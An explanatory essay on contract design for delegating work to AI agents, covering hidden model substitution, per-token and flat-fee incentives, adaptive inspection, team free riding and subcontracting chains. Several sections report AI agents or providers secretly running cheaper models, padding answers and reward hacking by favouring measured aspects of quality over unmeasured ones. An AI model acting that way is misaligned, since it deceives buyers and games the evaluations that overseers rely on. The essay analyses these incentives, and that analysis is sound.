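An AI contractor's effort is mostly computing. The agent or its provider decides which model handles a request and how many tokens that model uses, and the buyer usually sees only the answer. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) addresses providers that charge for a strong model and secretly run a cheaper one. It cites Cai and colleagues, who concluded that a buyer can hardly detect the substitution from the answers alone.

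The usual per-token prices reward a provider for using too many tokens and too weak a model. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and its computing costs $4 per million. It earns 0.6 cents on an answer of 1,000 tokens and 1.8 cents on an answer of 3,000, even if the extra tokens are padding. If it switches to a model that costs $1 per million, it earns 0.9 cents on the short answer and 2.7 cents on the long one. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, add that an agent paid by the token has a reason to overthink simple problems.

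A flat fee removes the provider's incentive to lengthen answers, but every token then costs the provider money. If a customer pays $20 a month and uses a million tokens of the $4 model, the provider keeps $16. If it halves the length of the answers, it keeps $18, and if it also switches to the $1 model, it keeps $19.50. Under either pricing method, the customer's main protection is to leave when they notice that quality has fallen.

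Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen offer an incident with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as preliminary evidence that agents economise in this way. Users complained that it had become worse at complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the decline to two design changes: the model now decided how long to think, and the default effort setting was medium. The changes saved the provider money, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out, but the changes also made answers faster, which many users want, so the incident does not show that profit was the reason.

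Paying for results gives the provider a reason to use more tokens when they improve the answer and to save them when they don't, but only if the buyer's test can distinguish good effort from bad. According to Dütting and colleagues, no set of payments can make the provider choose an action if some mix of cheaper actions produces the same results with the same probabilities. So if a cheap model scores as well as an expensive one on the buyer's test, payments based on that test cannot get the provider to use the expensive one. This is harmless if the test covers everything the buyer cares about, because then the cheap model is good enough.

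### Inspecting only some of the answers

Good tests cost money, and Saig and colleagues asked when a buyer should pay for one. In their adaptive contract, the buyer first sees a free but crude signal. The contract states which signals lead to a good test and what the buyer pays in each case.

They worked out such a contract for a provider that secretly chooses among three OpenAI models. The free signal was whether an answer had at least 250 characters. In the inspection, which cost $0.30, a person compared the answer with a reference answer from GPT-4. An answer that won the comparison was worth $2 to the buyer. The probabilities came from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts.

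| Model | Cost per answer | Share of answers that are short | Short answers that win | Long answers that win | Average value to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.00030 | 21% | 22% | 5% | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.00028 | 10% | 39% | 44% | $0.88 |
| GPT-4o | $0.00468 | 11% | 46% | 55% | $1.08 |

In the best contract, the buyer inspects only short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. Long answers get $0.03 without inspection. With GPT-4o, the provider receives on average:

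0.11 × 0.46 × $0.47 + 0.89 × $0.03 ≈ $0.050

After paying for computing, it keeps about 4.6 cents with GPT-4o, compared with about 4.5 cents with either of the other models, so it chooses GPT-4o. The buyer pays those 5 cents plus an average of 3.3 cents for inspections, and keeps about $1.00 of the $1.08. Inspecting every answer would cost 30 cents per answer.

The buyer's $1.00 is 14% more than it could get from a contract based only on length. The table shows that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produce long answers almost equally often, so a bonus for length can't cover the extra cost of GPT-4o. A large bonus for short answers would favour GPT-3.5 Turbo, which writes the most of them. A buyer who pays only by length therefore has to settle for GPT-4o mini, which is worth $0.88 and costs the buyer almost nothing.

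The 14% figure was calculated from benchmark data on models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Saig and colleagues did not offer the contract to a provider or observe a model changing its behaviour. They assumed that the provider would choose whatever paid best, even if the difference was less than a tenth of a cent. The size of the gain is also uncertain. When they resampled the prompts 100 times, the adaptive contract was strictly better in about 90% of cases, and in those cases the gain was mostly between 1.5% and 21%. The contract kept its advantage when they raised or lowered the cost of inspection fivefold.

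In a second calculation, Saig and colleagues used results from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, for six more recent OpenAI models. GPT-5 fixed 65% of the bugs and GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8%, but GPT-5 cost about eight times as much (140 versus 18 in the model's units). If payment depended on a single pass or fail, the bonus formula would give (140.19 − 17.74) ÷ 0.052, or about 2,350, almost seventeen times the cost of running GPT-5. More tests make the models easier to tell apart. With each test priced at 125, the best arrangement was three initial tests and an extended set of 17, which the buyer runs only after certain results in the first three.

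Inspection can also use up the buyer's entire gain. In another of their examples, good work costs the contractor 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, but the buyer can recognise it only by paying 1 for an inspection. The buyer pays 1 to the contractor and 1 to the inspector, and so gains nothing.

A buyer can save on inspections by inspecting at random, half as often, and doubling the payment for a good result, which leaves the contractor's average pay unchanged. But the buyer can repeat this change until it is promising an enormous sum that it almost never pays. Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical. They rule them out either by assuming that the buyer cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance, or by requiring that an inspection can only reduce the payment. Under either rule, random inspection sometimes still saves money.

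### The share at which a contractor switches models

Saig and colleagues let the provider choose only the model. In Sreenivas and Larson's version, the contractor also chooses how many tokens to spend, and the buyer pays it a share of the value of the result. They assume that accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off:

accuracy = M × (1 − e^(−k × tokens))

Here M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k determines how fast it gets there. The token count excludes the initial tokens the model needs before it can produce any answer. The contractor's profit is its share of the accuracy, valued at one unit of money per percentage point, minus the cost of all its tokens. It keeps adding tokens until its share of the next improvement no longer covers the cost of the extra tokens.

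Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small models that anyone can download. One pair was Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters (1B) and with three billion (3B), which they tested on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They set the price of a token at 0.005 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger. Their fitted values give the following results:

| Contractor's share | Profit with 1B | Profit with 3B | Contractor's choice | Accuracy | Left for buyer |
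|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1B, about 580 tokens | 45% | 36 |
| 40% | 15.5 | 16.4 | 3B, about 610 tokens | 71% | 43 |
| 60% | 25.1 | 31.1 | 3B, about 700 tokens | 75% | 30 |

The contractor switches to the larger model at a share of 36.7%. Accuracy then jumps from about 47% to 70%, and the buyer's payoff rises from 30 to almost 45. This share is the best for the buyer, because a higher one only buys a few more tokens and a lower one gets the weaker model. A buyer who raises the share from 20% to 30% would pay more for hardly any improvement, and might wrongly conclude that paying for results does not work.

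Sreenivas and Larson then let a simple learning algorithm play the contractor. It tried different models and token budgets on real questions and learned which combinations earned the most. After 2,000 rounds it switched at 40.9%, reasonably close to the prediction. For most other pairs of models on MATH, the learned switching point was within 10 to 15% of the predicted one. In one pair, the stronger model was so expensive that the contractor would not switch even if it received the full value of the result, so the cheaper model was also the better choice for both sides together.

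The right share depends heavily on the work. For the same two Llama models, it was higher on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, at 58.9%. For two DeepSeek models, it was lower on MMLU-Pro (30.9%) than on MATH (73.1%). Sreenivas and Larson chose most of the prices for the stronger models so that a switch would occur at a share between 0 and 100%, so these percentages are not estimates of what a real contractor would charge.

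The researchers also replaced the learning algorithm with larger language models, which they told to maximise profit. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B and DeepSeek R1 70B all chose the stronger model more often as the share rose. But they spent fewer tokens than the most profitable amount, and two of them often picked the stronger model when the share was too low to justify it. A contractor that follows its incentives this imprecisely may need a larger share than the theory predicts. The experiment does not test whether models would pursue profit without being told to.

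### Effort moves to what the buyer measures

All these contracts assume that the buyer can measure what it wants. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom examined jobs in which the buyer can measure only some parts well. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

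In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker's cost depends on the total attention given to all tasks, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. They found that the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. The best contract is sometimes a fixed wage, even when the buyer can measure one task well and the worker responds strongly to bonuses.

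The adaptive contract for the three OpenAI models has this weakness, because Saig and colleagues treat the length of an answer as a fixed property of each model. Length is a free signal, but it is useful only if the provider can't easily manipulate it, and a provider could instruct GPT-4o to keep every answer under 250 characters. If 46% of the answers still won, the provider would earn an average of about 22 cents per answer instead of 5. The buyer would have to inspect every answer, and its payoff would fall from $1.00 to about $0.40.

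Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents in general. Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluation without doing what the evaluation was meant to encourage. In their model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort between several aspects of quality. The weight it gives to each aspect is:

weight if measured = λ × reward for the aspect + (1 − λ) × its true importance

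weight if not measured = (1 − λ) × its true importance

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The rest comes from the agent having adopted the buyer's actual goal.

Suppose a program should be both fast and secure, and each quality has an importance of 1. The buyer measures only speed and sets its reward at 1, and λ is 0.5. Speed then has a weight of 1 and security a weight of 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on speed and 20% on security, instead of half on each. If the buyer triples the reward for speed, the split becomes 94% to 6%.

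Wang and Huang prove that an agent of this kind never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured aspect and usually puts in less. They use the result to explain why models write overlong answers when evaluators tend to score longer ones higher. They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents use more tools, because the buyer must check how each pair of tools works together, not just each tool. Five tools form ten pairs, and twenty form 190. But the proof assumes that effort on one aspect doesn't help another, whereas a test for speed may also expose badly written code that would have been insecure. The number of unmeasured aspects is also a poor guide to the damage, since many pairs of tools may hardly matter to the buyer.

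One way to reduce the multitask problem is to weaken the incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this may be why a newspaper pays a freelance writer by the word but gives a staff reporter a fixed wage. A fixed wage only works if the worker has another reason to take care. The contractor in the booking example would be careless under a flat fee, because only the bonus gives it a reason to be careful. An AI agent needs a reason from its training, its owner's instructions or the risk of losing future business. If it has one, a small bonus for the measured part of the work may be enough, and will distort the rest less than a large bonus would.

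The buyer can also measure more of the work. If it checks security as well as speed and rewards them equally, the agent in the example goes back to splitting its effort evenly between the two. But the extra checks must cost less than the improvement is worth, a problem that adaptive contracts address.

Where neither reply is enough, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing the job so that one worker gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest, with weak ones. A buyer could pay one agent a bonus for features that pass their tests, and a second agent a fixed fee to look for security faults. Because the second agent has no bonus to earn, it loses nothing by using its whole budget on security, but it still needs a reason to use the budget at all.

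A buyer can sometimes restrict the agent's choices instead of rewarding the right one. Saig and colleagues mention hardware that could prove which model produced an answer. The buyer could then specify GPT-4o in the contract and pay little more than its computing cost. However, the buyer still would not know whether the agent had used its tokens on anything useful.

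## Subcontracting chains and contracts that can be broken

Like the shopkeeper, a contractor that hires a subcontractor pays for effort it cannot see. In *An overview of incentive contracting*, Kraus (1996) worked out how one self-interested software agent or robot, the manager, can get another to do a task carefully without watching it work.

The manager could offer a favour in return, but barter works only if each side can do something the other needs. The tester in the booking example may never need an application built. If the manager pays in money, the tester's owner can spend it on anything. Kraus therefore proposed a monetary system for agents, with the profits going to their owners.

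The contract she recommends depends on what the manager can observe and on how much luck affects the result.

| Situation | Contract |
|---|---|
| The manager sees the effort | Pay only if the contractor makes the required effort |
| The manager sees only the result, and effort fully determines it | A "forcing contract": pay only for the result that the required effort produces |
| Luck also affects the result, and both sides are risk-neutral | The manager usually keeps a fixed sum and the contractor gets the rest |
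| Luck also affects the result, and the contractor dislikes risk | For each level of effort, find the cheapest payments that induce it, then choose the level that leaves the manager the most |

In one of Kraus's examples, a cleaning company's robot (the manager) hires another company's robot (the contractor) to collect garbage for recycling. The load turns out to be worth 8 or 10. High effort costs the contractor 2 and brings the better load seven times in eight. Low effort costs 1 and brings it one time in four. The manager keeps 6.75 in either case, which leaves the contractor 1.25 or 3.25. After costs, high effort earns the contractor 1 on average, the same as it could earn by doing something else, and low effort earns it 0.75, so the contractor chooses high effort.

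This is the same idea as selling the firm. It works here because even the worse load covers the manager's 6.75, whereas a failed booking application is worth nothing. Kraus also reports that monitoring a risk-neutral contractor brings no gain under her assumptions, because the manager can already limit the contractor's pay to what it would earn elsewhere. A buyer who cannot fine the contractor is worse off, and adding a middleman makes the buyer's position worse still.

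### The cost of a middleman

Suppose the contractor passes the whole booking job to a subcontractor that has the same choice. It can work carefully, which costs $10 and has a 90% chance of success, or carelessly, which costs nothing and has a 50% chance. The subcontractor also needs a $25 bonus to work carefully, and the contractor now has to offer it.

Let B be the bonus that the shopkeeper pays the contractor for a working application. The contractor can offer the subcontractor $25 and get careful work, or offer nothing and get careless work. It prefers careful work if:

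0.9(B − 25) ≥ 0.5B

0.4B ≥ 22.5

B ≥ 56.25

At $56.25 the shopkeeper expects to keep 0.9 × $43.75, or about $39.40. If she offers no bonus, she gets careless work but keeps $50 on average, so she offers none. A direct hire would have left her $67.50.

The loss arises because each link in the chain needs its own incentive. Care costs the subcontractor $10, but the contractor has to spend an average of $22.50 to get it. The shopkeeper must then pay the contractor enough to make that $22.50 worth spending, which leaves the contractor a profit of about $28 and the subcontractor $12.50. Each additional middleman multiplies the necessary bonus by 2.25. With two middlemen, the bonus would be about $127, more than the application is worth.

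A middleman also causes a loss when workers hide their costs instead of their effort. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies an employer who can reach workers only through a platform. In its example, a task is worth 4 if it succeeds, which happens half the time, so its average value is 2. Each of two workers has a cost between 0 and 1, so hiring either one is always worthwhile. If the employer could run a second-price auction herself, she would keep 1.33 on average. When she has to use the platform, her best option is to give it about 42% of the value. The platform then refuses workers whose cost is above 0.42, to keep wages down, and a third of the time it hires nobody. The employer keeps 0.77 on average, 42% less than she would from her own auction. For some distributions of costs, this loss disappears as the number of workers grows, because competition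 lowers wages without the platform having to turn workers away.

The shopkeeper's simplest way to reduce the loss is to contract directly with the subcontractor and pay the middleman a fee for the introduction. She gains $17.50 by getting careful work directly instead of careless work, so she could pay a fee of up to that much.

The shopkeeper could also dictate the terms of the subcontract. *Delegated Contracting* (2025) examines how a principal can restrict the contracts that an intermediary may offer. If the shopkeeper requires a $25 bonus for the subcontractor and can check that the contractor offers it, the contractor no longer decides whether to pay for careful work. The shopkeeper then has to pay only the $25 plus some compensation for the contractor's effort.

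A contractor can be worth including in the chain if it knows the work well enough to judge it. Suppose it can recognise careless work with a $3 inspection. It can then pay the subcontractor $10 for careful work and nothing otherwise, so careful work costs it $13 instead of $22.50. A bonus of $32.50 is now enough, and the shopkeeper keeps $60.75. She would still keep more by hiring the subcontractor directly, but she may not know where to find it.

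*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists four options for an agent with a task: do it alone, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, hire an outside agent it trusts, or hire an outside agent it doesn't know. An owner can instruct its own sub-agent, so the extra margin is mainly a cost of hiring outside agents. The contractor should weigh that cost against whatever the outside agents do better.

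### Leaving for a set penalty

Subcontracts for a single job also have to deal with what happens after signing. A contractor's computing may fail, or a better offer may arrive. The parties could write a clause for each possible event, but *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) points out that owners cannot foresee every event and that there are soon too many combinations to manage. One side may also lie about an event that the other cannot observe.

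Letting a contractor leave for free solves this but costs the manager money. In a variant of Kraus's garbage example, the contractor discovers after signing how hard the job will be. If it has to stay, the manager keeps 7.125 on average. If it can leave and earn 1 elsewhere, the manager must pay enough to make it stay even when the job is hardest, and keeps 6.875.

Sandholm and Lesser propose a middle course, the levelled commitment contract. It sets a price and a penalty for each side. Either side can leave at any time, without giving a reason, by paying its penalty to the other.

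Suppose a buyer agrees to pay a contractor $30 for a job that costs the contractor $20 to do. The contractor is then offered $60 for another job that also costs $20 but needs the same time slot. The penalty for leaving the first job is $15, and the buyer can find a replacement for $35.

| | Contractor stays | Contractor leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's profit | $30 − $20 = $10 | $60 − $20 − $15 = $25 |
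| Buyer's cost | $30 | $35 − $15 = $20 |

If the contractor leaves, it gains $15 and the buyer gains $10. Under a binding contract, they would have to negotiate a release to get the same result.

The penalty can also be too high or too low. If the outside offer were only $40, leaving would gain the contractor $10 before the penalty and cost the buyer an extra $5 for a replacement. They would be $5 better off overall if the contractor left, but a $15 penalty would make it stay. If instead the penalty were $5 and a replacement cost $50, which is $20 extra, the contractor would leave for the $40 job and gain $5, while the buyer would lose $15 after receiving the penalty. The ideal penalty equals the buyer's extra cost, much like Pigou's tax, but the parties have to set it before they know what a replacement will cost.

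Even a sensible penalty can keep both sides in a contract too long, because each may wait for the other to leave. If the other side leaves first, the side that waited pays nothing, collects the penalty and can take its own outside offer. Sandholm and Lesser illustrate this with a contract priced at 52.5, which the buyer can leave by paying 30 and the contractor by paying 20. The buyer may find the same work elsewhere at any price from 0 to 100, and the contractor may get any offer from 0 to 110. Each knows only its own offer, and the contractor must decide first.

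A contractor that ignored the buyer's plans would leave for any offer above 72.5, the price plus its penalty. But the buyer will leave if it finds a price below 22.5, which happens 22.5% of the time. Suppose the contractor has an offer of 80:

leaving now = 80 − 20 = 60

waiting = 0.225 × (80 + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5 ≈ 65.4

So the contractor waits, leaving only for offers above 87. The buyer usually stays too, and the contractor gets 52.5 when it could have had 60.

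The breakable contract is still better than any binding one. Without a contract, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the contractor expects to earn 55, so there is no fixed price that both would accept. With the breakable contract, the buyer pays about 45.8 on average and the contractor earns about 61.7. The result assumes that both know the range of possible offers. Sandholm and Lesser show that biased beliefs can lead an agent to sign a contract that loses it money.

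Each side also wants to announce its decision last, because an agent that hears the other is leaving can claim that it meant to stay. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that both sides send their decisions encrypted and exchange the keys only after both messages have arrived.

Levelled commitment is particularly useful to a middleman, which can accept a job before it has found a subcontractor and pay to leave if it finds none. But one exit can set off others. If a subcontractor pays the middleman $15 to leave, and the middleman then has to pay the buyer $40 to leave, the middleman loses $25. Sandholm and Lesser recommend penalties that rise over time, so that agents can rearrange their plans early but not undo a long series of contracts late. They report that Mitsubishi applied levelled commitment to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

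### Hold-up

A party that would lose little by leaving a contract can threaten to leave unless it gets better terms. Economists call this hold-up when the other party already depends on the contract.

The contractor in the earlier example can test its application for $30 or pay the specialist tester $20. If it must first spend $4 converting the application to a format that only this tester uses, hiring the tester still saves it $6. But once it has spent the $4, the tester can demand $28, and the contractor will pay because doing its own testing would cost $30. It ends up spending $32. A contractor that expects this will not convert the application. It will spend $30 on testing that the two could have done for $14, with $4 going to the conversion and $10 to the tester's own costs.

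The buyer of a service can do the same thing. If the tester has finished a report that is useless to anyone else, the contractor can offer $5 for it instead of $20. The tester has already spent its $10, so $5 is better than nothing.

An exit penalty protects the contractor if it is large enough. If the tester leaves and pays a $10 penalty, the contractor can do its own testing for $30, at a net cost of $20. This equals the agreed price, so the contractor has no reason to accept a higher one. With a $5 penalty, the tester could push the price up to $25.

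Another protection is to pay in stages. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (2026) analyses contracts under which the buyer pays for progress partway through, or ends the job if progress is poor. In the paper, these payments are meant to encourage effort, but they also leave each side with less to lose at any one time.

Hold-up can also occur after a contractor reports honestly. Kraus describes contracts that induce a contractor to reveal private information, such as its efficiency. Once the manager has this information, it often gains by renegotiating. A contractor that expects renegotiation will be less willing to tell the truth, so the manager must be able to commit to the original terms.

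Hold-up is less of a risk when AI agents do standard work. If ten testers accept the same format, the contractor can replace one that raises its price. An agent that has spent three weeks learning a company's code is harder to replace, so its owner is in a better position to demand more money.

### Budgets that pass down the chain

A subcontractor can also run up a large bill without demanding a higher price. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two of the four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000.

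Their remedy is a contract that limits what an agent may use, without setting its pay. It has seven components:

- input: what the agent receives
- output: what it must deliver, and at what minimum quality
- skills: the tools and abilities it may use
- resources: limits on tokens, calls to other services and money
- time: when it starts and how long it may run
- success criteria: the conditions that count as fulfilling the contract
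- termination conditions: events that end the contract whether or not the work is done

An agent that delegates work writes the same kind of contract for each subcontractor, and the budgets it hands out cannot total more than its own. An agent with 100,000 tokens could keep 10,000 in reserve and give three subcontractors 30,000 each. If one finishes with 12,000 left over, those tokens go back into the shared pool.

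Ye and Tan tested limits of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens per problem to 3,461, and the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop in problems solved was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. At $10 per million tokens, the limits save about 31 cents per problem. If the loss is real, it outweighs that saving whenever a solution is worth more than about $4.40.

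The token limit itself probably had little effect, because usage varied so little between the limited runs that none of them can have reached 50,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the cap on rounds, which was six for the other group, and from prompts that told the agents how much budget they had left. The experiment did not separate the effects of the cap and the prompts.

In a second test, three agents researched 50 topics in sequence, and the budgets they received never exceeded the total. However, one agent used 56,000 tokens on a 40,000-token budget before the system stopped it. A monitor receives a model call's token count only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but cannot interrupt one that is using too many tokens. An owner who must not exceed a limit should set the budget somewhat below it and also cap the length of each call.

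A budget does not limit the number of middlemen, because an agent can pass on part of even a small budget. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes permissions that limit the number by allowing delegation only down to a fixed depth. A permission can also expire at a set time or require the approval of several parties.

A budget limits what a buyer can lose to waste, but it gives a subcontractor on a flat fee no reason to be careful.

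### Who pays when a subcontractor fails

Suppose the tester misses a fault, and the shopkeeper loses $200 in bookings. If the contractor promised her a working application, she can claim the $200 from the contractor's owner, no matter who did the testing. The contractor's owner can then try to recover the money from the tester's owner. If the tester limited its liability to its $20 fee, the contractor's owner bears the other $180.

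Making the contractor liable gives it a reason to check its subcontractors. Suppose a $5 inspection would reduce the chance of a $200 loss from 10% to 4%, which saves $12 on average. A contractor liable for the full loss will pay for the inspection. If its liability is capped at $50, the inspection saves it only $3 on average, so it will skip the inspection and leave most of the risk with the shopkeeper. The same happens if its owner has only $50 to pay with.

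Ye and Tan note that most language-model agents exist for a single task, so punishing them afterwards is pointless. They instead hold the agent that allocated the budgets accountable, though a claim for damages must still go to that agent's owner. Kraus likewise noted that in a one-off deal, the manager's owner may have to answer to the contractor's owner if the manager does not pay.

In a long chain, it may be unclear which owner that is. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent may pass instructions along without thinking about them, so that a small misunderstanding at the top causes harm several links below. They propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask for new authority. The firebreaks would be stricter for irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, than for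 drafting an email.

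## Free riding when a team shares one payment

Unlike agents in a subcontracting chain, which each have their own contract, the members of a temporary collaboration split what the project earns. An agent that works less carefully therefore bears only part of the loss, a problem economists call free riding.

Suppose two agents with different owners are assigned to one project and split the value of its output equally. Each can work, which costs it $10 and adds $16 to the output, or shirk, which costs and adds nothing. If both work, they produce $32 at a cost of $20. But an agent that works gets back only $8 of the $16 it adds, so whatever the other agent does, it ends up $2 worse off than if it had shirked. Neither agent therefore has a reason to work, and both shirk.

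An unequal split does not help. An agent with a 70% share would get $11.20 of the $16 its work adds, so it would work, but the other would get only $4.80 and shirk. Changing the split when output is low does not help either. An agent will work only if shirking, which lowers output from $32 to $16, also lowers its pay by at least $10. Nobody can tell from the output who shirked, so both agents' pay would have to fall by at least $10, or $20 in total, but the amount to share falls by only $16.

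### Holmstrom's theorem

If each agent's work added $24, an equal split would return $12 for $10 of effort, and both would work. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no team can escape the problem this way when its members can vary their effort continuously. The theorem covers two or more agents under these assumptions:

- More effort by any agent raises output and costs that agent more, and luck plays no part.
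- Each agent's payoff is its pay minus the cost of its effort.
- The efficient plan requires some effort from everyone.
- Pay depends only on total output, and the members always receive all of it. (This is what budget balance means in work on teams. Payments that merely stay within the money available meet only a weaker version of it.)

Under these assumptions, no sharing rule makes the efficient effort levels a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own effort. This is true even of rules that fine some members to pay others.

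Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a short argument and then explains why it is incomplete. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort adds exactly as much output as it costs:

output added = cost of the effort

But an agent stops where its own return equals its cost:

its share of an extra dollar × output added = cost of the effort

Both equations can hold only if every agent receives the whole of each extra dollar, and two agents can't both receive the same dollar. The argument is incomplete because it covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly, and a team could instead pay a bonus for reaching a target.

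The full proof also rules out bonuses. Suppose an hour of work adds $20 to output, and working h hours costs an agent h² dollars. The efficient plan is 10 hours each. If one of two agents works 9.9 hours instead, output falls by $2 and the agent saves $1.99. To deter this, its pay must fall by at least $1.99. The other agent could have caused the same shortfall, so its pay must fall by at least $1.99 too. Total pay must therefore fall by at least $3.98, although output fell by only $2. For small enough cuts in effort, the saving is always almost as large as the lost output, so a team of n agents would have to cut total pay by about n times the lost output.

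The loss from free riding grows with the size of the team. With two agents and an equal split, an hour of work earns each agent $10, so each works 5 hours and the team gets 75% of the possible surplus. With ten agents, an hour of work earns each agent $2, so each works 1 hour and the team gets 19%.

### An outsider who keeps the money

The theorem no longer applies if the members sometimes receive less than the whole output. In the two-agent example, suppose each agent receives the total output minus $16, and an outsider keeps anything left over and collects any fines.

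| | Output | Payoffs with an equal split | Payoffs with output minus $16 | Outsider receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | $32 | $6 and $6 | $6 and $6 | $0 |
| One works, one shirks | $16 | −$2 and $8 | −$10 and $0 | $16 |
| Neither works | $0 | $0 and $0 | −$16 and −$16 | $32 |

Each agent now gains or loses the full $16 that depends on its work, so both agents work, and the outsider receives nothing. Holmstrom concluded that the principal has a new role, which is to run such schemes. He suggested that this gives firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers an advantage over partnerships that distribute everything to their members.

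The rule depends on fines. If pay cannot fall below zero, an agent that expects its partner to shirk will be paid nothing whether or not it works, so it shirks too. Both agents shirking is then an equilibrium, though both working still is as well.

The promise to give up the money is also hard to keep. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that after a failure, all the members would want to cancel the contract and share the output. If one agent shirked, the output is worth $16 and the contract gives the members none of it. An agent that expects them to split it anyway will shirk. The outsider therefore needs a firm claim to the money and a reason to insist on it.

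But an outsider with a claim to the money gains from failure. It could secretly offer one agent $7 to shirk, which is more than the $6 the agent would give up. The outsider would keep $9 of the $16, and the honest partner would lose $10. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that the outsider's moral hazard can make the scheme unworkable. They use this to explain why organisations more often supervise workers, even though supervision uses up resources that the scheme would save. A buyer who pays nothing for an unfinished application but keeps the code has a similar reason to welcome failure.

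The honest partner loses its $10 even without a bribe, because the rule does not distinguish it from the shirker. An agent could also shirk to harm a competitor, which would cost the agent $6 and its partner $16. If work can fail by chance, honest agents will sometimes lose money through bad luck. Suppose each agent's work fails 10% of the time. Working is still worthwhile, since it raises the agent's expected pay by $14.40. But even if both agents always work, at least one will fail 19% of the time, so the outsider collects $3.20 on average without doing any work. The members could ask the outsider to pay them that amount in advance, but this would not protect an honest agent from a careless partner.

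### Doing without the outsider

Rasmusen showed that a team whose members dislike risk can sometimes achieve efficient effort while sharing out all its output. If output is low, a random draw decides who gains and who pays. Suppose two agents have produced only $16, and a coin toss gives one of them $116 and makes the other pay $100. An agent that shirked expects $8 on average, more than the $6 it would have earned by working. A risk-neutral owner would therefore have it shirk, but a cautious one might prefer the certain $6. For larger teams of identical agents, Rasmusen proved that fining everyone except one randomly chosen winner achieves efficient effort if any rule that shares out all the output can.

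The draw has to happen immediately, because until then all the members would rather cancel it. Once it has happened, the winner will block any attempt to renegotiate. But the threat of a draw would hardly affect an agent whose owner is close to risk-neutral, such as a large company.

A team could also measure more than one aspect of its output, such as the speed, faults and memory use of a piece of software. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition under which a team can nearly always achieve efficient effort while sharing out the whole payment, without large fines. The number of separate output measures must be larger than the agents' total number of separate effort choices divided by one less than the number of agents. Two agents with one effort choice each need at least three measures, since 2 ÷ 1 = 2. Ten such agents need only two, since 10 ÷ 9 is about 1.1. However, the condition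 shows only that a suitable rule exists. To write one, the team would have to know how each agent's effort affects each measure.

If the team can observe each agent's effort directly, it can keep the equal split and make any agent that shirks pay $3 to a partner that worked. When the partner works, shirking then earns $5 instead of $8, which is less than the $6 from working. When the partner shirks, working earns $1, while shirking earns nothing. The $3 stays within the team, so the budget balances, and the team needs no outsider or lottery.

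### Contracts between learning agents

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applies contracts based on observed actions to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. One agent proposes a binding contract to transfer reward between agents, and the others can refuse it. The transfers add up to zero, as with the $3 payment. The paper proves that if agents can observe everything and have enough kinds of contract to choose from, every equilibrium in which they act rationally at each stage gives the group its best outcome. This does not contradict Holmstrom's theorem, because the contracts can depend on who did what.

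The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024), covers simple one-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. The experiments used contract types that the researchers designed by hand.

In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) had an outside principal learn the payments instead. They tested this in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps and pick up coins. An agent gains 1 from a coin of its own colour and 0.2 from any other coin. A selfish agent takes every coin it can reach, even those worth five times as much to the other agent.

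The principal recommends a move to each agent and pays according to what both agents do. It looks for the smallest payments that make following its recommendation each agent's best choice, whatever the other does. In training, the agents reached the best possible total reward with payments of just over 30% of that total. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents under the learned payments. These agents followed the recommendations in about 80 to 90% of situations and did almost as well. When the researchers spent the same amount but paid the agents a fixed proportion of the total reward, the agents did much worse, because this paid too much in some situations and too little in others.

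Holmstrom's problem does not arise here either, because the principal sees both agents' moves and adds money from outside instead of dividing what the agents have earned. Ivanov and colleagues studied hidden actions, but only with a single agent. In a market, somebody would also have to fund the 30%.

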